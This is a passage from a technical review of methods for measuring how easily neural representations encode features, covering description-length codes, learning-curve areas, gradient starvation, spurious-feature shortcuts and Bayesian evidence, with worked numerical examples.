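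With almost a million examples, the control tags are more predictable from layer 0 than real parts of speech are, because parts of speech sometimes depend on context, which layer 0 lacks, and control tags never depend on it. The accuracy result correctly reflects this, although Voita and Titov call it wrong because they expect a good measure to favour real linguistic structure. The codes also show that the control tags take much more learning. This is probably more useful for forecasting what a network will pick up from a limited fine-tuning set, though the experiment did not involve any fine-tuning.

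The codes also separated layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy did. Accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the layers, and their order could change with the random seed. One seed gave 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The online code was about 20% longer for layer 2, and it was longer with all five seeds. The researchers repeated the comparison between real and control tasks with ten probe settings, and the codes were more consistent than accuracy.

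### Trained and untrained networks

The same researchers then compared ELMo with a version in which they replaced everything above the word vectors with random matrices. They used seven linguistic tasks, and the layer 1 results for four of them appear below.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Online code, trained / random (kilobits) | Variational code, trained / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
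| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 603 / 877 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 228 / 306 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 |

For parts of speech, a difference of about 2 points in accuracy corresponds to an online code that is 53% longer for the random network than for the trained one. The random network still did much better than word vectors alone, for which the online code took 462 kilobits. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random network less than half as much as it helps the trained one. This is true of compression, a ratio, which rises from 24.5 for word vectors alone to 38.5 for the random network and 58.8 for the trained one. But measured as a difference in kilobits, the random network's saving over word vectors is 62% of the trained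 network's.

The two codes gave mostly consistent results. On the last task in the table, however, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55, against 65 for the random one). The codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently on two of the seven tasks, recognising names and classifying relations, although the differences were small.

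### Why the codes disagreed on images

Blier and Ollivier had found a far larger gap between the two codes when they trained whole networks to classify images. For CIFAR-10, the uniform code takes 166 kilobits, their best variational code took 89.0 and their best online code took 45.3. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the uniform code takes 199 kilobits and the online code took 4.10. The paper reports 22.2 kilobits for the variational code in its main results and 24.1 elsewhere, both more than five times the length of the online code.

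This was surprising because variational training directly minimises the variational code length, while ordinary training does not aim for a short online code. Theory also suggested similar results. For a well-behaved model with *d* parameters and enough data, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach *nH*(*Y*|*X*) + (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits, where *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty per label once the input is known. But that result assumes, among other things, that the data come from the model and that the parameters can be uniquely identified, and neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

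The variational length is never less than −log₂ of the Bayesian evidence, and it exceeds this limit whenever *β* differs from the exact distribution of plausible weights. Blier and Ollivier suggest that their optimisation may not have found the best *β*, or that independent Gaussians may be too simple to describe the plausible weights of a deep network. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the online code. They doubt that the prior was the cause, since Gaussian priors of different widths gave similar results.

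He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, found that the prior can matter a great deal. They trained networks to generate MNIST digits and compared two versions of the online code, one that averages over uncertain weights and one that uses a single best setting of the weights. The averaging version came close to the single-setting version only when the prior's standard deviation was around 0.1, and it did best with no prior term at all. They attributed part of its weaker performance to the use of simple Gaussian distributions. Blier and Ollivier's networks had a different task, so the results do not directly conflict.

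On ELMo, the variational code was a little shorter than the online code for both the real and control tasks. Voita and Titov, who used a newer variational method that removes unnecessary units, speculate that Blier and Ollivier's results came from the particular method they used. The size of the learning problem may also matter, because Voita and Titov's probe started from good representations, while Blier and Ollivier's image networks had to learn everything from pixels. No experiment here varies the method and the size of the problem separately.

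The online code can also be shortened. Blier and Ollivier reduced the CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits by letting the sender use the best of several models for each block. A large network may predict badly at first, sometimes worse than the uniform code, and switching lets the sender encode those early blocks with a better model.

Both codes therefore give upper limits on the true description length. Overestimating both features by the same amount doesn't affect the difference between them, but the ranking could change if the overestimate is larger for one feature, perhaps because Gaussians poorly describe the shape of the probe's plausible weights. A researcher should therefore use the same code for both features, and can be more confident in a ranking that both codes produce.

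### The argument over biased datasets

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that much of the problem with accuracy comes from the test data. They examined 17 commonly used probing datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. In a part-of-speech dataset drawn from the same newspaper text that Voita and Titov used, they calculated that a probe could classify 97% of the test items just by memorising training items. A probe that scores well on such a test may have learned little from the representations beyond the identity of each word.

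The researchers then removed the test items that a probe could answer by memorising. For a small neural-network probe on the newspaper dataset, accuracy fell from about 97% to 84% on BERT and from about 83% to 49% on a randomly initialised BERT. The gap grew from 14 points to 35 without any change to the probe or the measure. The random network lost more accuracy than the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets. Filtering did not always help. With a linear probe, a randomly initialised BERT still did slightly better than the trained one on a set of difficult pronouns.

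These results show that accuracy can distinguish trained from untrained networks when the test is hard enough, but not that description length was misleading. The comparisons also differ, because Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors in their random network, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra's random networks had no trained parts. Repetition also shortens the online code, since words in later blocks will often have occurred in earlier ones. A researcher who wants to measure more than memorisation should probably filter the data whichever measure they use.

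Ray Choudhury and Kalra also object on theoretical grounds. For a simple probe with *d* weights and a large dataset with *n* labels, describing the probe should take close to (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits. This depends only on the size of the probe and the number of labels, so it would be the same for any two representations or features, and description length would add no information beyond the final loss.

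The formula does not fit the probe in the ELMo experiment. That probe had about 2.07 million weights, more than twice the number of labels, so the formula gives about 20,500 kilobits for the model alone. The online code took 173 kilobits at layer 0 for the labels and the model together. The approximation holds when there are many more labels than weights, so it may well apply to a small linear probe with a very large dataset. Then two features with the same final loss would have almost the same description length.

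Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore argue only that description length may be unnecessary for some large datasets, and say that their paper is not a general criticism of the method. Ray Choudhury later co-wrote *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses a description-length probe to help evaluate explanations that mark the most important parts of a model's input.

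### Recent uses

Most researchers who measure description length use the online code to describe what a representation contains. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to measure how well models of word formation encode phonological features. The paper reports compression instead of raw bits, to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the same code to study where language models encode gender.

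Donoway and colleagues applied the online code to fine-tuning. The whole language model is the probe and is updated after each example or batch, so the code length is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data. Subtracting the test loss gives the excess description length. They use it to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If the model already has the ability, a little information from the labels can produce a large improvement. The paper develops the idea with mathematics and toy models but does not compare competing features.

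In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used description length to predict which feature a network would rely on. They generated images of handwritten digits and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from some random noise, and its colour was a spurious feature. To find the description length of a model that uses each feature, they trained networks on versions of the data in which only that feature predicted the label, calculated the length of the online code and subtracted the final loss.

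They then assumed that a network trained on *N* examples would use whichever feature had the smaller total of model cost plus *N* times the loss per label. Suppose colour has a model cost of 50 bits and a loss of 0.4 bits per label, while shape has a model cost of 290 bits and a loss of 0.1 bits per label. The totals are equal at *N* = (290 − 50) / (0.4 − 0.1) = 800, so the network should use colour with fewer than 800 examples and shape with more.

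To test such predictions, Marty and colleagues trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. They also varied how reliable the features were and tested a second kind of competition, between shape and a complicated watermark. Across all conditions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

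This is strong evidence that the difficulty of learning a feature affects whether a network uses it, but it comes from one family of artificial images and from networks that started with random weights. The forecast also combined the description length of the model needed for each feature with how well that feature predicted the label in the training data. Measuring description length on a pretrained network's representations gives only the description length, not how well the feature predicts the label, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could change the description length by making complex features easier to learn.

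## Learning speed and the area under the learning curve

The online code is short when a probe learns a feature from few examples, so it already measures one kind of learning speed. "Learning speed" can also mean how few training steps a probe needs on a fixed dataset. Researchers summarise each with the area under a learning curve, but the two speeds can rank features differently.

### Few examples or few steps

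Suppose two linear probes start with their weights at zero and predict labels of +1 and −1. They learn by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 1. The first probe predicts whether a sentence is in the past tense, and its input is a single number, which is 0.1 for past tense and −0.1 otherwise. One example is enough to determine the correct weight, which is 10. But because the input is small, each step removes only 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 steps.

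The second probe predicts whether the subject of a sentence is one of eight words chosen arbitrarily from 16 possible subjects. Its input has 16 entries, with a 1 for the word that occurs and 0 for the others. The probe can learn nothing about a word it has not seen, so it needs at least 16 examples. Once it has an example of each word, every step removes a sixteenth of the remaining error, so the error halves in 11 steps. The past tense therefore takes fewer examples to learn than the word list, but more steps.

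Learning speed, measured in training steps, depends on the scale of the representation's entries. If the tense entry were ±1 instead of ±0.1, the first probe would learn the correct weight in a single step, even though the representation would contain the same information.

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a limited dataset, so both kinds of speed could affect which feature a network learns to use. In a single pass through a large dataset, every step uses new examples, so the two counts differ only by a factor of the batch size.

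### Defining the area

Let ℓ(*n*) be a probe's average loss on new inputs after it has trained on *n* examples. The area under the learning curve between *n*₁ and *n*₂ is the integral of ℓ(*n*) over that range. Dividing it by *n*₂ − *n*₁ gives the average height of the curve. Researchers can only train a probe on a few amounts of data, so they add up or average the losses at those points. They can also count the examples a probe needs to reach a fixed loss.

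The area also depends on what the researcher plots:

- **Loss or accuracy.** In the case above, both probes classify every input correctly after one step on the full dataset, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. The curves for accuracy would be identical, while the curves for loss would be far apart.
- **Training or validation data.** A large probe can memorise random labels, so a curve of training loss over many passes partly measures how fast the probe memorises.
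- **Linear or logarithmic axis.** On a logarithmic axis, going from 100 to 200 examples counts as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so early learning has more influence on the area.

The 1,000-label example shows how much the choice of axis can matter. The table gives the loss per label in the last three blocks for features A and B, and for a new feature, C. The probe learns C more slowly than A at first but predicts it better in the end. Weighting the blocks equally is close to using a logarithmic axis here, because each block roughly doubles the amount of data.

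| Feature | Labels 101–200 | Labels 201–400 | Labels 401–1,000 | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted by block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

B is the hardest feature under both weightings. A is easier than C when the blocks count equally, but harder when larger blocks count for more.

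The online code weights blocks by their size. Its length can be written as

*L*(online) = *t*₁ log₂ *K* + Σ (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the average loss, in bits, of the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels when it predicts the next block. The sum is the area under a curve that stays at height ℓᵢ from *t*ᵢ to *t*ᵢ₊₁. The area therefore equals the online code length minus the cost of the first block, which is the same for any two features with the same number of possible values. Both measures must then rank the features identically.

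This holds only if the curve plots loss on labels the probe has not yet seen against the number of examples, on a linear axis. A separate validation set gives the same area on average as the next block. Training loss also works if the probe makes a single pass over the data and the researcher records each loss before the probe learns from that example. Using accuracy, a logarithmic axis or repeated passes can change the ranking. Lovering and colleagues report that the area under the validation loss curve sometimes gives different results from the online code.

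The difference in weighting can be large. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* splits the dataset into 11 blocks, the last of which contains half the labels. The probe trained on the first ten blocks therefore determines the codelength for half the dataset, but it would account for only a tenth of the average if the ten blocks after the first were weighted equally.

### What pretraining supplied and what training added

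In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) used the online code to measure how quickly whole language models learn new tasks. They wanted a measure that, unlike final accuracy, gives better scores to models that need fewer examples.

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Training BERT on other language tasks first, including other question-answering datasets, raised its final F1 score on SQuAD only from 86.5 to 87.1, but shortened the online code from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. For ELMo, the same extra training raised F1 from 81.8 to 82.3 and shortened the code from 113.0 to 54.5 kilobits.

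Not all of this reflects better representations. The extra training also taught the output layer to answer questions, so BERT already had an F1 score of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. The versions without extra training had to encode the first 10,000 answers with the uniform code. Yogatama and colleagues describe this as a major reason for the difference. They also note that the online code counts examples but does not fully account for the amount of training, so it could miss a difference in the number of training steps.

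In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used learning curves to separate what a model had learned in pretraining from what it learned during the test. They built eight reasoning tasks, most of which ask a model to fill in a blank. For example, a model had to say whether a 21-year-old is younger or older than a 35-year-old. A model that answers correctly without further training must already have the ability, but one that answers incorrectly may fail only because of the wording. *Life after BERT* (2022), which uses the same tasks, gives this ambiguity as the reason the tasks come with training sets.

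On most tasks, Talmor and colleagues froze the representations and trained the small output network on 62 to 4,000 examples. They summarised each learning curve by its maximum accuracy and by an average weighted towards the smallest training sets. They related this average to the online code, although the online code gives small training sets the least weight. In the age task, they trained on ages 43 to 120 and tested on ages 15 to 38.

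| Model, age comparison | Accuracy without training | Weighted average | Maximum | Average drop without the surrounding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT, whole-word masking | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| Word vectors only | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |

Both pretrained models reached 100%, but RoBERTa could do the task almost perfectly from the start. The last column shows a control that removed nearly all the language, leaving two numbers with a blank between them, and replaced the answers with nonsense words. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to chance, so its performance depended on what it had learned about language. BERT's accuracy fell much less, which suggests that it learned part of the task from the new examples.

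Another task was to judge how often a statement holds, with five answers from "never" to "always". BERT's accuracy rose from 10% without training to a maximum of 57%, but the model with only word vectors reached 56% and had the same weighted average, so pretraining apparently contributed very little. A curve can therefore rise because the task is easy to learn from examples, whatever the representation. Like the high scores from untrained networks, this is less of a problem for forecasting.

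### How a fast feature slows down its rival

Cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect networks to rely on whichever feature they learn first. The training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If one feature has raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the signal from that example is a fiftieth of what it was. The network then gets little signal for learning a second feature that occurs in the same examples, even if that feature predicts the label equally well.

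*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

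The paper also gives a formal definition. It treats features as directions in a linear approximation of the network, rather than as yes-or-no properties of the input. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of direction *i* in the training data, and *z*ⱼ* the fully trained network's response to direction *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

so that strengthening *i* makes the trained network respond less to *j*. The researchers prove that this happens to the weaker of two features when the examples couple them in a particular way. The proof covers only two-class problems and networks wide enough for the linear approximation to hold. Their proposed remedy penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which removes the coupling in the approximation. In the example with points on a plane, it restored the curved boundary.

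This mechanism mainly depends on how many training steps a feature takes to learn. In a linear model, the squared strength of a direction determines how fast gradient descent learns it, which is why the tense probe removed only 0.1² = 1% of its error per step. The online code measures how many examples a feature takes to learn, so it should predict starvation only to the extent that features learned in fewer steps also need fewer examples.

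### Simple spurious features delay the target

If the spurious feature sometimes gives the wrong answer, the training signal for the target feature never disappears. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how much weaker it becomes. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. One group of entries determined the target feature, a separate group determined the spurious feature, and the rest were noise. The two features agreed in a fraction λ of the examples, so they were unrelated when λ = 0.5.

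In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of all the entries in its group. Parities become exponentially harder to learn as the group grows, so the researchers could control the difficulty of each feature. In the other version, each feature was a "staircase", a sum of products in which each term multiplies the previous term by one more entry. Learning the short products helps with the longer ones, so staircases are much easier to learn than parities of the same size.

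Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. They counted how many epochs of 10,000 examples it took for the network's answers to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the target feature on balanced data, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the target slowed learning. The strength of the spurious correlation, λ, made little difference until it reached about 0.8, after which the delay grew sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the target perfectly.

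Part of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose one part of the network has learned to make the best possible predictions from the spurious feature alone. It then gives the correct label a probability of λ when the features agree and 1 − λ when they disagree. The examples where they agree make up a share λ of the data and each has a signal of 1 − λ. Those where they disagree make up a share 1 − λ and each has a signal of λ. The total is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing, so the signal for the target shrinks by a factor of

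4λ(1 − λ).

This factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99, however simple the spurious feature is. But the network learns a simple feature sooner, so the signal for the target is weak for longer.

The spurious feature only delayed learning of the target when data was unlimited, but the delay could become permanent when data was limited. When the researchers trained networks on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low correlation with the target.

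Pretraining greatly reduced the effect. In a further experiment, the researchers paired photographs of trucks and cars with simpler images, such as handwritten zeros and ones, that usually matched the label. An image network trained from scratch was sensitive to how simple the added images were and how often they matched the label, while a network pretrained on ImageNet was largely insensitive to both. This fits the idea that the effect depends on relative ease, because pretraining had probably already made trucks and cars easy to tell apart. But delays measured in networks trained from scratch may therefore be a poor guide to fine-tuning.

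### Forecasts from the order of learning

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, in one simple setting, a network ends up using the feature it learns first. The label is the exclusive-or of two input entries, and a third entry usually matches the label. A two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. After about as much training as it would need to learn exclusive-or without the third entry, the network is right on almost all examples where the third entry matches the label and wrong on almost all the others.

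The proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The researchers have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually also learns exclusive-or. The order of learning may therefore predict reliance correctly early in training but incorrectly later.

The order in which networks learn features is not always clear, either. In Qiu and colleagues' parity task, networks learned the spurious feature well before the target, but with staircase functions they learned both at the same time. Learning both together caused problems for methods that stop training early and treat the examples a network still gets wrong as likely counterexamples. On staircases, the overlap between the examples these methods selected and the real counterexamples stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

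*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports another failure of early learning speed, using pictures of land birds and water birds. A network with random starting weights learned one version of the shortcut label faster than the true label, but a second version more slowly. It had begun by classifying every bird as a land bird, the more common class. The researchers conclude that early learning speed can miss a shortcut if the network learns a different one first.

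Later training can also undo the effects of early learning. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* found that image networks relied less on texture, or began to rely on it later, if texture predicted the label poorly early in training. Fine-tuning on data where texture predicted the label well could quickly remove this benefit. A forecast based on the order in which a network first learned its features would have missed the change, so it is safer to measure how easily each feature can be read again just before fine-tuning, and to account for how well each one predicts the new labels.

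## Bayesian evidence

Accuracy and the online code score trained probes. Bayesian evidence scores a whole probe family by averaging over its possible weights. With labels *y*, representations *x* and a prior *α* over the weights *θ*, the evidence is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *α*(*θ*) d*θ*

Bayesian evidence is also called the marginal likelihood. Its −log₂ is a code length, so by this measure a feature is easy to extract if the code is short.

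### Families that are too simple or too flexible

Suppose four inputs all have the label 1. The table compares three probe families on these labels and on a mixed sequence. Every unknown probability has a uniform prior, so all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start.

| Probe family | Evidence for 1, 1, 1, 1 | Evidence for 1, 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1 with probability 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
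| One unknown probability, shared by all inputs | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| A separate unknown probability for each input | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The 1/5 is the integral of *θ*⁴ from 0 to 1. The first family is too simple, because it cannot learn that 1 is common. The third is too flexible. One of its settings predicts all four labels with certainty, but each of the other 15 possible sequences has an equally good setting, so the family does not favor any sequence over the others.

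For any family, the evidence for the 16 sequences adds up to 1. A family can therefore give one sequence a higher probability only by giving others a lower one, as the second family does with the mixed labels. The evidence is highest for a family that can fit the labels but could not have fitted many others equally well.

### Predicting one label at a time

By the chain rule of probability, the evidence is also a product of predictions:

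*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Each factor averages the predictions of all the probes in the family, giving more weight to those that predicted the earlier labels well. When the labels share one unknown probability of being 1, the first prediction is 1/2. Seeing a 1 makes high values of that probability more plausible, so the next prediction is 2/3, followed by 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, the same as the integral. In bits, the labels take 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32, or 2.32 in total, compared with 4 for the uniform code.

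This is an online code that updates after every label and averages over probes instead of training one. Unlike with ordinary online codes, its length doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For example, if one of the four labels is 0, the evidence is 1/20 wherever the 0 occurs.

Cross-validation holds out some examples and predicts them from the rest. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log evidence is equivalent to a cross-validation score averaged over every possible held-out set of every size. The score therefore includes many predictions made from very little data.

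Online codes for neural networks do not equal the evidence, because they use one trained network at each step. If the example used the best-fitting weights at each step, as in one of the codes that He and Lin compared, the predicted probability of a 1 would be 1 after the first label. The other three labels would then take no bits, and the total would be 1 bit. But if the fourth label were 0, it would take infinitely many bits, whereas the Bayesian average gives it a probability of 1/5. Blier and Ollivier used standard training methods, such as dropout and early stopping, which help to prevent such extreme predictions, so their code is neither the Bayesian one nor the best-fitting one.

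Retraining only between blocks also changes the code length. If the Bayesian learner updated only after the first label and then predicted each of the other three with a probability of 2/3, the code would take 2.75 bits instead of 2.32. An online code can therefore be shorter or longer than the evidence code, and the two may rank features differently.

### How much the variational code adds

The number of bits by which the variational code exceeds the evidence code has an exact formula. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights once the labels are known:

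*p*(*θ* | *y*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *α*(*θ*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

Solving this for *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) and substituting it into the variational code length cancels the prior and leaves

*L*(variational) = −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) + KL(*β* ‖ posterior)

where *β* is the sender's approximation to the posterior. (Blier and Ollivier print the two distributions in the divergence the other way round, but the derivation gives this order.) For four labels of 1, the posterior has the density 5*θ*⁴, and three choices of *β* give these lengths:

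| Density of *β* | Bits for the weight | Bits for the labels | Total | Excess over the evidence code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the prior) | 0 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 3.45 |
| 2*θ* | 0.28 | 2.89 | 3.16 | 0.84 |
| 5*θ*⁴ (the posterior) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 0 |

The negative of the variational length is called the evidence lower bound. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* points out that any variational inference method can therefore be used to estimate the code length.

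### Training speed as an estimate

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, used the chain rule to show that the negative log evidence is the area under a Bayesian learner's loss curve. A model that needs few examples to predict well therefore tends to have high evidence.

Averaging over all plausible weights is rarely possible. An alternative is to draw one setting of the weights from the posterior at each step and add up the losses. On average, this overestimates the evidence code length. In the four-label example, it averages 3.01 bits instead of 2.32. The excess is the sum of the divergences between each posterior and the next, so it is larger when individual labels change the posterior a lot. Averaging the predictions of several draws before taking the logarithm reduces the excess.

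Under certain assumptions about noise, training a linear regression model or an infinitely wide network from random starting weights can produce exact draws from the posterior. The losses recorded during training then give a valid bound on the evidence. Lyle and colleagues tested this on linear models with 30 inputs, of which only the first 15 were informative. The true evidence and all their estimates were highest for the model that used exactly those 15.

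For ordinary networks the connection is only an analogy. The researchers trained several networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found that the sum of a network's training losses correlated strongly with its test loss. They also found that, within a single network, units in the last hidden layer that predicted the label well over the course of training tended to receive larger weights in the output layer.

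That last result matters for forecasting because it concerns which of several internal signals a network comes to use. The paper also proves a version of it for linear models. The best linear combination of the models gives the most weight to the one with the highest bound on the evidence, provided that the models' predictions are equally aligned with the labels and their errors are unrelated. But the researchers measured the units' losses during training, so they did not forecast anything, and they describe their neural network results as preliminary.

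### The Laplace approximation

A probe with thousands of weights has far too many possible settings to average over directly. The usual shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most plausible weights, *θ*\*, and treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on them. With natural logarithms and *d* weights,

log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*\*) + log *α*(*θ*\*) + (*d*/2) log 2π − ½ log det *H*

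- **log *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*\*)** is how well the best weights fit the labels.
- **log *α*(*θ*\*)** is how plausible those weights were under the prior. It is low if the probe needs unusually large weights.
- **(*d*/2) log 2π** comes from the formula for the volume under a Gaussian.
- **−½ log det *H*** depends on how precisely the labels determine the weights. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of −log [*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *α*(*θ*)] at *θ*\*. If small changes in the weights ruin the fit, the determinant of *H* is large and the evidence is low.

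The last three terms sum to the log of the Occam factor, which is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior.

Suppose six of eight labels are 1 and the probe again has one unknown probability with a uniform prior. (With four labels, all 1, the best value lies at the edge of the range, where the approximation breaks down.) The best value is 0.75, and encoding the labels with it takes 6.49 bits. The prior adds nothing and the last two terms add 1.38 bits, for a total of 7.87, close to the exact answer of 7.98. Describing the same probe by its log-odds instead of its probability gives 8.02 bits, because the approximation depends on how the weights are expressed.

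The main practical difficulty is the size of *H*, which has *d*² entries. A layer with 100 hidden units reading a 768-number representation has 76,800 weights, so its *H* would have about 5.9 billion entries. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the calculation manageable. They approximated *H* using only the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, plus the curvature of the loss and the prior. They then treated each layer separately and broke its part of *H* into two much smaller matrices, whose eigenvalues give the determinant.

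Their method also tunes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Stronger weight decay means a narrower prior. During training, it alternates between improving the weights and adjusting the weight decay to raise the estimated evidence, without validation data.

For a linear regression probe with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the integral has an exact formula. *LogME* (2021) uses this formula to rank pretrained networks for a new task. The ranking forecasts how well each network will suit the task, not which feature it will rely on.

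### Twenty-eight probing tasks

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) applied the Laplace method to probes to find out which representation makes a linguistic task easiest to learn. For each representation, they calculated the evidence for linear probes and for networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, all with tuned weight decay, and kept the highest value.

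They argue that comparing representations is fair only if each has the probe that suits it best, although the result still depends on which probes are available. They also describe description length as equivalent to the evidence for probabilistic models. This is true of the Bayesian code but not, in general, of the online codes that researchers calculate with retrained probes.

The 28 tasks included identifying parts of speech, tense, number, case and grammatical relations between words in six languages. They also included four English tasks about whole sentences or passages, one of which was MNLI. For the word-level tasks, the researchers compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built from pieces of the word.

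FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every Turkish task about single words. The researchers attribute the Turkish result to the fact that Turkish builds words with many suffixes, which suits a representation made from word pieces. BERT had higher evidence for case in every language except Turkish, and for grammatical relations in all six languages. On the four English tasks, the language model T5 had the highest evidence.

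On word-level tasks, the best probe for a pretrained representation usually had at least one hidden layer. On two of the English tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and recognising entailment, a linear probe was best for every representation. But the evidence on those two tasks was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes may have been predicting little more than the most common label, and the result may not mean the information was easy to read.

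Even linear probes could overfit. When the researchers weakened the weight decay of a linear probe for German parts of speech, the gap between its training and test losses grew and its evidence fell. They also gave each weight its own decay strength in linear probes for English parts of speech. This forced a group of weights almost to zero for every representation.

Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The paper presents this as a solution to the high accuracy that Zhang and Bowman found with untrained networks, but it did not test an untrained network, which mixes information from neighbouring words. One of its random representations gave every example a new random vector, which carried no information about the word. The other gave each word its own random vector, which identified the word but not its context. The results show that evidence is low when a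 representation contains nothing useful, which is an easier test than a comparison with an untrained network.

### Does high evidence mean good predictions?

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that researchers often misuse the evidence when choosing models. It measures how likely the labels were under the prior, whereas researchers usually want to know how well a model will predict new labels after training. A model with a vague prior can predict poorly at first, learn quickly and end up predicting better than its rivals, but its early predictions still lower its evidence.

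They demonstrated this by fitting waves to 100 noisy points. The true curve combined waves of nine frequencies. One model allowed all nine and the other only three. With more than 50 points, the nine-frequency model made better predictions, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the simpler model. (Log evidence can be positive for continuous outputs.) The simpler model had higher evidence until there were 297 points. A nine-frequency model with a better prior, under which higher frequencies were likely to be weaker, predicted well and had higher evidence than the simpler model.

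For this reason, Lotfi and colleagues recommend dropping the first factors in the chain rule and scoring only the predictions made after a certain number of examples. Fong and Holmes suggest a similar preparatory phase, partly because the full evidence can be sensitive to the prior.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to forecast reliance. Early predictions may be a poor guide to a model's final performance, but they show which feature a network can learn from a few examples, and this could determine which feature it uses after fine-tuning on a small dataset. With a large dataset, later predictions are probably more relevant. Nobody has established how many early predictions a forecast should leave out.

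Lotfi and colleagues also dispute the claim that models that train faster have higher evidence. They constructed a model that learned from fewer examples than another model but had lower evidence, because its first predictions were much worse. This difference in first predictions should matter less when the same probe is used to measure two equally common features. If the prior over the probe's weights is symmetric around zero, the average prediction for the first label is 1/2 for both features, so both learning curves start at 1 bit.

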